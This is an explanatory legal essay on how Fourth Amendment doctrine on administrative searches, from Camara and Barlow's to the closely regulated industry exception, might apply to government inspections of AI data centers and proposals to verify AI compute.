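# Fourth Amendment limits on government inspection of AI data centers

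## What is an administrative search, and what would inspectors examine at an AI data center?

An administrative search is an official inspection to check whether someone is complying with a regulatory law. Examples include a city inspector walking through a warehouse to look for fire hazards and a federal officer visiting a mine to check that it is safe. Police searches, by contrast, aim to find evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment limits both. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court has normally required officials to get a warrant for a routine inspection if the occupant won't let them in.

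An AI data center is a building or campus of servers that companies use to train or run AI models at scale. Several policy writers want inspectors to visit the largest ones, sometimes without notice, to count chips or check what a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) has told the government. The leading Supreme Court cases on inspections deal with homes, warehouses, gun dealers, mines, junkyards and hotels, so any account of how they apply to AI data centers is an inference.

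### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment has two clauses. The first gives people a right to be secure in their persons, houses, papers and effects against unreasonable searches and seizures. The second requires a warrant to be supported by probable cause and a sworn statement, and to particularly describe the place to search and the people or things to seize.

"Search" has a narrower meaning in Fourth Amendment law than in ordinary speech. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the usual test, from *Katz v. United States* (1967), as a reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that society is prepared to recognize. Walking uninvited into the private part of a building plainly qualifies. A warrant is a judge's advance permission to search. In a criminal case, probable cause means good reason to believe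 that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The overall standard is reasonableness, and courts generally presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable, at business premises as well as at homes, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains.

Companies also have Fourth Amendment rights. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), a case about a chemical plant, the U.S. Supreme Court majority considered it plain that an industrial facility has some Fourth Amendment protection and that Dow could reasonably expect privacy inside its covered buildings. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented in part, noted that colonial merchants had felt general warrants acutely because officers used them to inspect business premises and goods. The Court has still given the government more latitude to inspect commercial property than homes, reasoning that the owner of commercial property has an interest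 in being free from unreasonable inspections, but not from all inspections.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A landlord who checks a server room under the terms of a lease is not conducting a Fourth Amendment search. A cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power or storage) usually isn't either when it audits its own users. But the amendment does apply to private parties who in effect act for officials. In *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal note on government oversight of computing power, Lu (2025) warns that courts may treat a provider as a government agent if the provider has no purpose of its own in monitoring customers.

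### Two documents called an "administrative warrant"

Many readers will know the phrase "administrative warrant" from news about immigration arrests, where it means something quite different from the warrant an inspector would bring to a data center.

An inspection warrant comes from a judge or magistrate, who reads the agency's application and can refuse it. The agency has to show less than the police would for a search warrant. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, it is enough that the agency picked the business under a general administrative plan. Still, in May 2025 Andrew Edison, a federal magistrate judge in Texas, refused the government's request for an inspection warrant to look for undocumented workers in the locked rooms of a business. Edison found that the proposed search was criminal in nature and the request far too broad, Inside Privacy reported.

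Immigration administrative warrants involve no judge. A supervisor at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signs Form I-205, the Warrant of Removal, and the agency's officers then make the arrest. On May 12, 2025, ICE's acting director issued a memo that let officers force their way into homes with only that form, although the agency had trained officers that it authorized no search, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone*. In *Can ICE Enter a Home to Make an Arrest*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2026) argues that the policy is probably unlawful, because Supreme Court decisions of the early 1970s require a neutral and detached magistrate and the executive branch can't serve as its own. Kerr calls this view tentative and notes that a 2021 district court ruling leans the other way. Bublé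 (2026), in *DHS Pauses ICE Home Entries Under Administrative Warrants*, reported that the Homeland Security secretary told a senator in May 2026 that the entries were on hold, though the department had not revoked the policy.

Kerr was writing about homes, but the business cases also require a neutral decision maker. If an AI regulator signed its own order to enter a data center, that order would very likely not be a warrant under the Fourth Amendment.

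### Why anyone wants to inspect data centers

One argument for inspections is that governments otherwise have to rely largely on what AI companies tell them. Heim, Fist and colleagues observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that neither the 2023 US executive order on AI nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed practical means of spot-checking (randomized inspections).

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how such checks might grow in stages. Auditors of the largest data centers would first receive detailed but anonymized usage reports. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about the computation. Later, regulators could visit to check that nobody had tampered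 with the chips and compare their findings with the reports. Belfield adds that visits would help show that no one had smuggled chips abroad in breach of export controls.

Much of the other writing concerns inspections under treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that national authorities compare companies' declared computing clusters with chip makers' sales records, then send inspectors to any site they suspect of holding a large number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections as deployable today, but notes that they are labor-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. It also cites a stricter grade of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect active deception, which the researchers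 who defined it do not consider feasible yet. Inspectors could therefore walk through a site and count racks today, but they couldn't reliably detect determined cheating.

### Three kinds of site

Who could object to an inspection, and to which part of it, depends on who owns what.

Some developers run their own data centers. One company then holds the building, the chips, the logs and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model), so inspectors deal only with that company.

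Other developers rent computing from cloud providers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, as examples. The provider owns the building and the machines, and the developer controls the code, data and weights on them. A provider can see billing details and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues judged that this is likely enough to tell a frontier training run from other work and to measure how much computing it used. The provider can't tell from this information what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To find out, it would need access to the customer's code and data, which encryption may prevent. Lu describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's data hidden from the provider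 even while the machine is processing it. An inspector with full access to the building might therefore be unable to read anything on the servers.

Some data centers are shared, an arrangement called colocation. A landlord supplies floor space, power, cooling and security guards, and several tenants install their own servers, usually in locked cages or rooms. The landlord may know little about what the servers are doing. An inspector who is inspecting one tenant may have to walk past other tenants' equipment, and permission to enter the building doesn't obviously extend to every cage in it.

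| What inspectors might want | Developer's own site | Cloud provider's site | Shared building | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Developer's halls | Provider's halls | Each tenant's cage | Entry |
| Power and network equipment | Developer | Provider | Mostly the landlord, some tenants | Entry, plus a view from outside |
| Job logs | Developer | Provider has usage totals, customer has the detail | Tenant | Records |
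| Model weights | Developer | Customer, on the provider's machines | Tenant | Records or entry |
| Staff interviews | Developer's engineers | Provider's operators on site, customer's engineers elsewhere | Landlord's guards, tenants' engineers | Entry, or an order to testify |
| Live readings from chips or meters | Developer | Provider | Landlord for power, tenants for chips | Remote data |

The last column matters most legally because courts treat these routes differently. Entry means officials physically go into space closed to the public, and the proposals involve a good deal of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips and then install security cameras to make sure declared chips don't leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking that a new data center has no hidden room for undeclared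 machines.

Records are files that a company hands over on demand, without inspectors entering the building. Agencies usually obtain them with an administrative subpoena, a written order that a court can enforce. Job logs clearly fit this category. Weights are harder to classify, because they are stored on machines inside the building but are also files that can be copied and sent. Belfield expects that outside testers will need structured access to a model, and perhaps the weights themselves. Interviews can also be conducted with or without entering the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes an on-site team that talks to key staff about security concerns, reviews code, and checks that the developer is running authorized software with its safeguards in place. An agency could also order the same people to testify somewhere else.

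Remote monitoring sends data out of the building without an inspector visiting or making a specific request, as with the challenges to randomly chosen chips that Belfield describes. Cases about inspecting warehouses and hotel registers give less guidance on this kind of monitoring.

An inspector would often need more than one of these. A chip count measures how much computing a site could do, not how much it has done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also points to advances in distributed training that will let many data centers work together on a single training run. Officials might therefore need logs from several buildings, possibly with different owners, to find out whether a run had passed a legal threshold.

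### What officials can see from outside

Some ways of checking on a data center are not searches, so the Fourth Amendment does not restrict them. *Dow Chemical* is the main authority. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected two power plants inside Dow's 2,000-acre complex in Midland, Michigan, with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second visit, the agency hired a commercial photographer instead of applying for an inspection warrant. The photographer flew over at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet and took about 75 pictures with a precision mapping camera. Dow guarded the site heavily on the ground and regarded the layout of its open-air equipment as confidential. It sued, won in the trial court and lost on appeal.

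The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against Dow, splitting five to four on the constitutional question. It held that taking aerial photographs of an industrial complex from navigable airspace is not a search. The majority reasoned that the spaces between plant buildings are more like an open field than the yard around a house, and that anyone with an airplane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures. Trade secret law made no difference, because the EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. The Court also held that an agency with investigative powers doesn't need explicit statutory permission to use observation methods available to the public.

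Powell objected that a rule tied to the method of surveillance would let privacy erode as technology advanced. When enlarged, the photographs showed power lines half an inch thick. The majority replied that the lines were visible only because they stood out against snow, and that the photographs showed no faces or secret documents.

The decision should let officials photograph whatever is visible of an AI data center from the air or a public road, which would show the size of the halls, the cooling equipment, the substation and the generators. These features give some indication of how much power the site can draw, but not of how many chips it holds or what they are computing. The ruling doesn't cover every instrument. The Court wrote that a device able to penetrate walls and record confidential discussions would raise far more serious questions. It also noted that the government had conceded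 that surveillance with equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. Satellite pictures are now sold commercially, so that concession probably carries less weight than it did in 1986, at least for images anyone can buy.

Infrared imaging is a harder case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using it to find hidden data centers, since servers give off heat. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that officers conduct a search when they use a sensing device not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could have learned only by going in. *Kyllo* concerned a house, and it is uncertain how far the rule protects a commercial building. A data center's owner could cite *Dow Chemical* itself to argue that the inside of a building is private.

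### Whether US law already gives inspectors a way in

The US measures that Lu surveys are far more limited than the audits that Belfield and others propose. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to a draft rule that would have required cloud providers to report certain large training runs by foreign customers, along with each customer's name, address and means of payment. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to carry out extra testing and due diligence, but the governor vetoed it. As Lu describes them, neither measure would have sent officials into a building. Lu's survey dates from fall 2025, so it would not cover any newer statute that gives officials a right of entry for AI safety inspections.

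Officials have rights of entry for other purposes, and AI companies are not obviously exempt. The Occupational Safety and Health Act authorizes federal inspections of workplaces in nearly every industry, though inspectors need a warrant if the employer refuses entry. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA enter premises and inspect monitoring equipment, and this power could apply to a data center campus that burns gas to generate its own electricity. However, an inspector who came to sample a turbine's exhaust would have no evident authority to count chips.

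## Why does inspecting a business normally require a warrant?

The rule that inspectors need a warrant when an occupant refuses them entry comes from three Supreme Court cases, decided between 1967 and 1978, about a San Francisco apartment, a Seattle warehouse and an Idaho plumbing firm. Any law on inspecting AI data centers would start from the same cases.

### Inspections before 1967

For more than 150 years, American cities sent out health and safety inspectors without warrants, and some punished people who kept them out. The Supreme Court approved the practice in *Frank v. Maryland* (1959). In that case, a Baltimore health inspector was looking for the source of rats that a resident had reported in her basement. Behind a badly decayed house nearby, he found about half a ton of rodent droppings mixed with straw and trash. The occupant, Frank, would not let him into the basement without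 a warrant, and a court fined Frank $20 under a city ordinance that penalized such refusals.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the great historical fight over searches had concerned evidence for criminal prosecutions and forfeitures. He reasoned that an inspector who only wanted a nuisance cleaned up touched at most the "periphery" of the interests that the Constitution protects. Frankfurter also stressed that Baltimore's ordinance required inspectors to have grounds to suspect a nuisance and to come in the daytime, and did not let them force the door.

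Justice William Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the Fourth Amendment protected everyone's privacy, not only that of criminal suspects. He added that a health official might get a warrant on a different kind of proof than the police needed. The time since the last inspection might be enough. Frankfurter dismissed this as a "synthetic search warrant," arguing that if the Constitution required a warrant at all, judges could not relax the conditions for issuing one. Eight years later, the Court adopted Douglas's approach.

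### Why the Court began to require warrants

*Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) arose from a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building in November 1963. The building's manager told the inspector that Camara, who leased the ground floor, was living in the back of it. The inspector said the building's permit did not allow this and asked to look around. Camara refused because the inspector had no warrant. He refused again two days later, then failed to obey a city order to appear at the district attorney's office. On November 22, two inspectors told him that the housing code gave them a right to enter any building at reasonable times, and he again refused. The city charged him with a crime that carried up to six months in jail and a $500 fine. Before the trial, Camara asked the California courts to block the prosecution, and they declined.

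The Supreme Court ruled for Camara by six votes to three and overruled *Frank* on this point. Justice Byron White's majority opinion conceded that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search for evidence, but called it anomalous to give people full Fourth Amendment protection only when they are suspected of a crime. White reasoned that law-abiding people also want to limit official entry to their homes, partly because a criminal might pose as an official. He also found that housing inspections were closer to criminal enforcement than the *Frank* majority had supposed, because cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts and Camara faced jail merely for refusing to let inspectors in.

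The city replied that its code already contained safeguards, so a warrant would add nothing. White disagreed because an occupant with an inspector at the door could not know whether the code called for inspecting that building, how far the inspector could lawfully go, or whether the inspector had proper authority. The occupant could challenge the inspection only by refusing it and risking a conviction. A magistrate could check all these things beforehand, without reconsidering the city's policy of canvassing an area. Without a warrant, the official in the field decided whether to enter, and the Court had consistently limited that kind of discretion by requiring a disinterested party to approve the search.

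San Francisco also argued that public health depended on routine inspections. The Court accepted that inspections were important but held that the need for a warrant depended on whether the burden of getting one would frustrate the purpose of the search. Nobody had argued that housing inspections would fail if inspectors needed warrants. Camara's case involved no emergency, and officials had time to visit three times.

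### How a judge can approve an inspection without suspicion

The Court then had to address the Fourth Amendment's requirement that every warrant be supported by probable cause. Camara argued that inspectors should have to show reason to believe that his particular dwelling violated the code. Inspectors usually have no such reason on an annual round. If Camara had won this argument too, any occupant could have stopped a routine inspection by objecting.

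White avoided that result by treating probable cause as a matter of reasonableness, which courts judge by weighing the need for a search against the intrusion. Police looking for stolen goods cannot search an entire city, because recovering the goods would not justify so much intrusion. They need grounds to believe that the goods are in a particular place. A housing code, by contrast, aims to bring every building up to a minimum standard, and experts agreed that only periodic inspection of all buildings would achieve this.

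White gave three reasons for considering these area-wide inspections reasonable. Courts and the public had long accepted them. Other methods would probably miss dangerous conditions, such as faulty wiring, that nobody can see from the street and that the occupant may not notice. The inspections were impersonal and did not aim to find evidence of crime, so they intruded relatively little on privacy.

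White therefore concluded that a magistrate has probable cause to issue a warrant if "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for an area inspection are satisfied for the building. The standards might depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood. The inspector does not have to know anything about the condition of the individual building.

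The ruling still let inspectors act without a warrant in an emergency, for example to seize spoiled food or enforce a quarantine. The Court expected most people to consent, so inspectors would normally apply for a warrant only after a refusal. In a detail that matters for shared data centers, the building's manager had let the inspectors into the common areas, but San Francisco did not contend that this permission covered the part that Camara rented.

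### Locked business premises

Camara's case concerned a home. On the same day, by the same six to three vote, the Court decided *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), which concerned a locked commercial warehouse. Seattle's fire code let the fire chief enter all buildings, except the interiors of dwellings, "as often as may be necessary". See, the warehouse's owner, refused to admit an inspector who came without a warrant as part of a routine citywide inspection. A court convicted him and imposed a suspended $100 fine.

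Seattle argued that its code exempted homes and that the Constitution let cities give businesses less protection. The Court rejected this. It had never excused an unreasonable police search because it took place in an office instead of a house, and it saw no reason to treat fire inspections differently. It also drew on its cases about administrative subpoenas, which let a company have a judge review an agency's demand before being penalized for refusing. White thought it untenable to give a company less protection against an inspector's physical entry than against a written demand for its files.

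Under the resulting rule, if the owner does not consent, officials must use a warrant procedure to compel entry to the "portions of commercial premises which are not open to the public", whether by force or by prosecuting the owner. At an AI data center, that would probably mean everything past the reception desk, and at many sites everything past the gate.

White accepted that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. The Court also declined to question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company opens for business or markets a product. It recognized that surprise may be crucial in business inspections, so it left open whether officials could sometimes get a warrant before their first visit.

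### A law that covered almost every workplace

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court extended the rule from local fire and housing codes to an act of Congress. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, or OSHA, allowed federal inspectors to enter "without delay and at reasonable times" any factory, construction site or other workplace, in almost any line of business.

On September 11, 1975, an inspector came to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing installation firm in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anybody had complained. Nobody had; the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, and because the inspector didn't have one, Barlow refused to let him past the customer area. Three months later, the Labor Department obtained a court order, but Barlow refused again and sued to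 stop the inspections.

Barlow won in the trial court and then in the Supreme Court, by a vote of five to three, with Justice William Brennan not participating. White again wrote the majority opinion. He reasoned that because colonial merchants had resented general warrants, it would make little sense if the Fourth Amendment did not cover places of business.

The government invoked an exception that the Court had made for closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms, and argued that businesses in interstate commerce had long been subject to federal labor rules. White replied that this would turn the exception into the rule, since nearly all businesses affect interstate commerce. The government also pointed out that Barlow had already opened the working areas to his employees. The Court agreed that employees may report what they see at work and that the government may use their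 reports, but an inspector without a warrant has no more right to enter than any member of the public. By the same reasoning, an engineer at an AI company could tell a regulator about an undeclared training run, but the regulator's staff could not enter the building to look for it without a warrant.

The government's practical argument was that inspections depended on surprise. Some hazards, such as structural defects, take time to fix, but an employer can quickly correct or hide many smaller violations, so the evidence might be gone by the time inspectors returned with a warrant. White replied that the Labor Department's own regulation required inspectors to withdraw and report to their superiors when an employer refused entry, so the department had evidently accepted some delay. He added that inspectors could preserve surprise by getting a warrant *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears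 only from the agency, and then returning unannounced.

That second reply works better for some violations than for others. A company could not easily move thousands of AI chips while inspectors were at the courthouse, but it could stop a training run or delete logs within minutes of turning them away. To keep the advantage of surprise in such a case, officials would need to bring a warrant on their first visit. OSHA's 1972 manual told staff to do this when they expected a refusal, but the agency had dropped the instruction by late 1977.

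The Court expected the great majority of businesses to consent to inspection, which would limit the burden of applying for warrants. The government had shown no widespread pattern of refusals, though Justice White admitted in a footnote that the ruling might encourage some businesses to refuse. To get a warrant, the agency would not have to prove that it suspected a violation, as long as it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

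### Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist, thought the majority had misread the Fourth Amendment. Because a routine inspection by definition involves no cause to suspect a violation, Stevens concluded that the amendment's warrant clause, which requires probable cause, does not apply to routine inspections of businesses. He thought courts should ask only whether an inspection program is reasonable. He argued that the Framers had feared sweeping warrants more than searches without warrants, so it was perverse for judges to weaken the conditions for a warrant in order to require warrants more often.

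Stevens also disputed the majority's prediction about consent. He argued that employers who knew they could refuse would do so more often, especially if they had something to hide. Inspectors tired of wasted trips might then seek a warrant before every visit, creating the burden that the majority had dismissed. Nobody could be sure, and Stevens would have deferred to Congress because the question was essentially empirical. In his view, the Labor Department's regulation proved little because the department wrote it when the law gave inspectors a right to immediate entry and refusals were likely to be rare.

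Justice Tom Clark's dissent in *See*, written for three justices, had already offered some evidence on this question. San Francisco required occupants to admit inspectors, and fewer than ten refused during 1965–66, a year in which the city inspected more than 62,000 apartments, hotels and dwellings. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants refused 2,540 of 16,171 requests, about one in six. Clark estimated that Portland had missed roughly 840 hazards as a result. These figures are for homes, and people may be more reluctant to admit inspectors to a home than to a business. Still, the figures suggest that the right to refuse makes a real difference to how many people let inspectors in.

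### Is a warrant without suspicion a formality?

The dissenters' strongest objection was that inspection warrants protect nobody. Clark predicted that cities would print them in pads of a thousand, identical except for the street number, and that magistrates would sign them as a matter of course. Stevens likewise wrote that the magistrate can decide only whether the inspection departs from a schedule that senior officials have drawn up. He argued that the business can already check the inspector's credentials, call the agency and read the limits of the inspection in the statute.

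White reasoned in *Barlow's* that a law without a warrant requirement gives officials "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. With a warrant, the owner knows that a neutral officer has found the inspection reasonable, authorized by statute, and part of a plan with specific neutral criteria. The owner can also read in the warrant what the inspectors have come to examine and where they should stop.

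The record in *Barlow's* lends this some support. When the Labor Department applied for its court order, it said the inspection was part of a program for enforcing the act, but it did not describe the program or give any facts showing why Barlow's firm fell within it. A magistrate who took the Court's criteria seriously would have asked for more. Judges do sometimes refuse, as the Texas magistrate judge Andrew Edison did in 2025.

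Recent litigation in Pennsylvania supports the dissenters instead. The borough of Pottstown inspects rental homes every two years. In its warrant applications, the borough stated only that it had been unable to get permission to enter, that its code required the inspection and that the code authorized a warrant. Magistrates issued the warrants. In *Rivera v. Borough of Pottstown* (2025), the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, an intermediate appeals court, concluded that the *Camara* test reduces the procedure to a "rubber stamp". It held that the state constitution requires individual suspicion before a judge can issue a warrant for such an inspection.

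Clark and the Pennsylvania court thus agreed that such warrants do very little, but Clark wanted to let inspectors enter without one, as they had before 1967, while the court wanted them to have evidence first. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents the Pottstown tenants and their landlord, goes further and argues that administrative warrants resemble the general warrants of colonial times and that courts should reexamine *Camara*.

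Inspection warrants partly resemble general warrants. Stern (1993), in *Warrants Without Probable Cause*, describes a writ issued in Massachusetts in 1755 that let its holder search ships by day or night, enter any warehouse or shop in the daytime and open any trunk or box there that might contain smuggled goods. Such writs lasted for the sovereign's whole reign and named no particular place, so the officer chose the targets. An inspection warrant names a place and limits what the inspector may examine, so it does not give the inspector the arbitrary power that customs officers had. But as with the old writs, no judge has found any reason to suspect the person whose premises officials will search. Stern writes that the Framers understood probable cause to mean that kind of particular suspicion.

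However, history does not clearly favor the critics. *The Death of Suspicion* (2010) points out that the Framers passed laws authorizing customs searches at sea without suspicion. This supports Stevens's position more than White's, because it shows that the founding generation accepted some searches without suspicion but does not show that it would have accepted warrants without suspicion.

The Supreme Court came close to endorsing the textual objection in *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987), a case about the search of a probationer's home. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices that the Constitution does not permit a judicial warrant without probable cause. Stern considers this an implicit challenge to *Camara*. But Scalia's opinion also acknowledged that "probable cause" means only reasonableness in administrative searches, and *Camara* is still the law.

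Stern distinguishes between using a warrant "defensively", to restrain officials who would be entitled to search anyway, and "offensively", to authorize a search that would otherwise be unreasonable. This distinction helps explain what divides the two sides. Those who think routine inspections are reasonable see the warrant as an extra protection, while those who think they are unreasonable see it as a license to intrude.

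An inspection warrant probably does little to protect a business from an unwise inspection program, but it can protect it from officials who single it out. Being singled out may be a more serious danger for AI companies than for homes. San Francisco had tens of thousands of homes to inspect, and its inspectors had no obvious reason to care about one more than another. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and an official with a grievance against one of them could easily find a pretext for repeated visits.

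The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed in June 2026 to hear Pottstown's appeal. PSAB, which represents the state's boroughs, has told that court that the lack of a recent inspection is itself enough for probable cause under a reasonable and objective ordinance. According to the Commonwealth Court, the Minnesota Supreme Court did not require individual suspicion in its 2017 ruling, but held that tenants must normally get notice and a chance to be heard before a judge issues the warrant. That would remove most of the surprise from an inspection. All these rulings concern rented homes and state constitutions, so they would not bind a federal AI regulator. A state regulator would have to watch whether courts extended them to businesses.

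### The default for AI data centers

If Congress passed a law that allowed officials to enter any AI data center at reasonable times to check compliance with safety rules, but did not mention warrants, the law would closely resemble the provision in *Barlow's*. Unless an exception applied, a company could refuse to let officials into areas closed to the public without a warrant, and the government could not punish it for refusing.

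A court that rejects warrantless inspections need not strike down the rest of the law. In *Barlow's*, the Court held the act unconstitutional only insofar as it authorized inspections without a warrant or an equivalent, and said the Labor Department could keep using its inspection powers through a judicial process that satisfied the Fourth Amendment. An AI regulator could presumably do the same. It would still not need a warrant to inspect a company that consents.

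The government would have some room to distinguish a data center law from OSHA. White limited the decision to OSHA and wrote that the reasonableness of other warrantless inspections would depend on each statute's enforcement needs and privacy guarantees. ELR's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978), published two months after the decision, questioned this limit, reasoning that the decision's logic applied equally to other inspection statutes. Stevens likewise warned that the ruling cast doubt on laws for inspecting mines and meat. But White had noted that some of those laws covered a single industry, where regulation might already be pervasive enough to justify an exception. A data center law would also cover only one kind of facility, while OSHA covers nearly every workplace in the country, and the government would almost certainly rely on that difference to defend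 warrantless inspections.

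## Which businesses may be inspected without a warrant?

The government would rely on an exception that lets officials inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant under certain conditions. The Supreme Court has recognized four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It has refused to apply the exception to two other categories, all businesses in interstate commerce (in *Barlow's*) and hotels (in 2015). Lower courts have accepted many more industries, and they disagree about what makes an industry qualify.

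To apply the exception to the warrant requirement, courts first decide whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is, they decide whether the inspection law contains enough safeguards. A company in a closely regulated industry can therefore still refuse a warrantless inspection if the law's safeguards are inadequate.

### Liquor and guns

*Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) involved a New York caterer licensed to serve alcohol. As the federal appeals judge Hartz recounts in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal tax agent who was a guest at a party there noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws. Agents later came and asked the company's president to open a locked liquor storeroom. He asked whether they had a warrant, and they said they did not need one. When he still refused, an agent broke the lock, and they seized bottles they suspected had been illegally refilled.

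The federal tax statute let officials enter, in the daytime, any building where people made or kept taxed goods, as far as necessary to examine the goods. The Supreme Court noted that England and the colonies had allowed officials to inspect liquor businesses without a warrant. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress imposed an excise tax on liquor and, to enforce it, let federal officers inspect distillers and importers without a warrant. The Court concluded from this history that Congress had broad power to design inspections of the liquor trade and that the rule in *See* did not apply. It nevertheless disapproved the search of Colonnade's storeroom because Congress had made refusing entry an offense punishable by a fine but had not authorized agents to break in.

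*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to gun dealing, which had a shorter history of regulation. A police officer and a Treasury agent inspected the books of a pawnshop whose operator held a federal license to deal in sporting weapons, then asked to enter a locked gun storeroom. When the operator asked about a warrant, the agent said the law authorized the inspection without one. The operator unlocked the room, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the license did not cover.

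The Gun Control Act of 1968 let officials enter a dealer's premises during business hours to examine guns and the records that dealers had to keep. The Court admitted that federal gun control had a shorter history than liquor control, but considered it central to preventing violent crime. It also thought surprise mattered more than in *See*, where inspectors were looking for building defects that an owner could not easily hide or quickly fix. The Court reasoned that inspections had to be unannounced and perhaps frequent to deter illegal gun sales, and that a warrant flexible enough to allow this would hardly protect the dealer. The dealer had also chosen the business and accepted a license knowing that inspectors would come, and the government sent each dealer an annual copy of the laws that defined the inspectors' powers.

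It remained unclear whether an industry needed a long history of supervision before it could be inspected without a warrant. In *Barlow's*, the Court wrote that such a tradition distinguished liquor and guns from ordinary businesses. Applied strictly, that statement would have ruled out warrantless inspections in most modern industries.

### Mines

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981) removed most of that obstacle. In July 1978, a federal inspector visited quarries owned by the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to check whether it had corrected 25 safety and health violations found earlier. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let the inspection continue without a search warrant. The inspector issued a citation, and the Labor Department sued to stop the company from refusing warrantless inspections. Dewey won in the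 trial court because stone quarries had come under federal safety regulation only in 1966.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision eight to one. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gave inspectors a right to enter any mine and banned advance notice. It required them to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. If a mine produced explosive gases, they had to inspect it at irregular intervals of five, ten or fifteen days. They also had to return to mines with past violations, and to go at once if a miner reported a violation or an imminent danger.

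Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for seven justices, found these rules very different from the open-ended inspection power in *Barlow's*. A mine operator knew that inspectors would come, roughly how often, and which published standards they would apply. Marshall doubted that a warrant would add much. The act also barred inspectors from forcing their way in. If an operator refused entry, the department had to seek an injunction in federal court, where the operator could argue that the inspection exceeded the law or ask for special protection of private information.

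Marshall deferred to Congress on the need for surprise. A Senate report had concluded that it was notoriously easy for mine operators to conceal many hazards if they had advance warning. Marshall also wrote that the "pervasiveness and regularity" of regulation ultimately determined whether inspectors needed a warrant. A scheme's age would often be important but could not be the only test, partly because new industries such as nuclear power could then never qualify for warrantless inspection.

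Two justices objected to this reasoning. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result only because the quarry was largely visible from outside. He argued that Congress had regulated illegal drugs heavily, and for longer than it had regulated mines, yet the Court would surely strike down a law authorizing warrantless searches for drugs. Heavy regulation alone therefore could not explain why mine inspectors needed no warrant.

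Justice Potter Stewart dissented because he thought the exception rested on implied consent. In his view, people who enter a trade that the government has long supervised accept that supervision. Quarries had existed since the beginning of the Republic, and many operators had entered the business before Congress regulated it, so they had not consented. Stewart warned that Congress could now "define any industry as dangerous, regulate it substantially, and provide for warrantless inspections." Courts are still troubled by the circularity behind his objection. If regulation lowers a company's expectation of privacy, the government can weaken the company's constitutional protection by regulating it more.

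### A Brooklyn junkyard and the Burger criteria

Courts now use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts from an open lot in Brooklyn behind a high metal fence. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers came in and asked for his license and his "police book," a record of the cars and parts in his possession. Burger had neither. He did not object when the officers announced an inspection, and they copied the identification numbers from several vehicles and parts. A police computer showed that some had been reported stolen, and prosecutors charged Burger with possessing stolen property and operating an unregistered business.

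New York law required vehicle dismantlers to show their records to any police officer or motor vehicle official who asked during business hours, and to let that person examine the vehicles and parts that the records had to cover. Refusal was a crime. The state's highest court struck the law down, reasoning that it merely gave the police an easy way to look for stolen goods. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three.

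Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, found junkyards closely regulated for several reasons. An operator had to register and pay a fee, keep the police book, and display a registration number on the premises, business documents and parts that passed through the yard. Violations could bring fines, criminal penalties or the loss of the license. Many other states had similar laws; Hartz counts 38 in the Court's footnote. New York had passed its law only in 1973 and added the inspection power in 1979, but Blackmun replied that automobile junkyards were also new and were a branch of an old trade. Officials had been able to inspect New York's junk shops without a warrant for at least 140 years.

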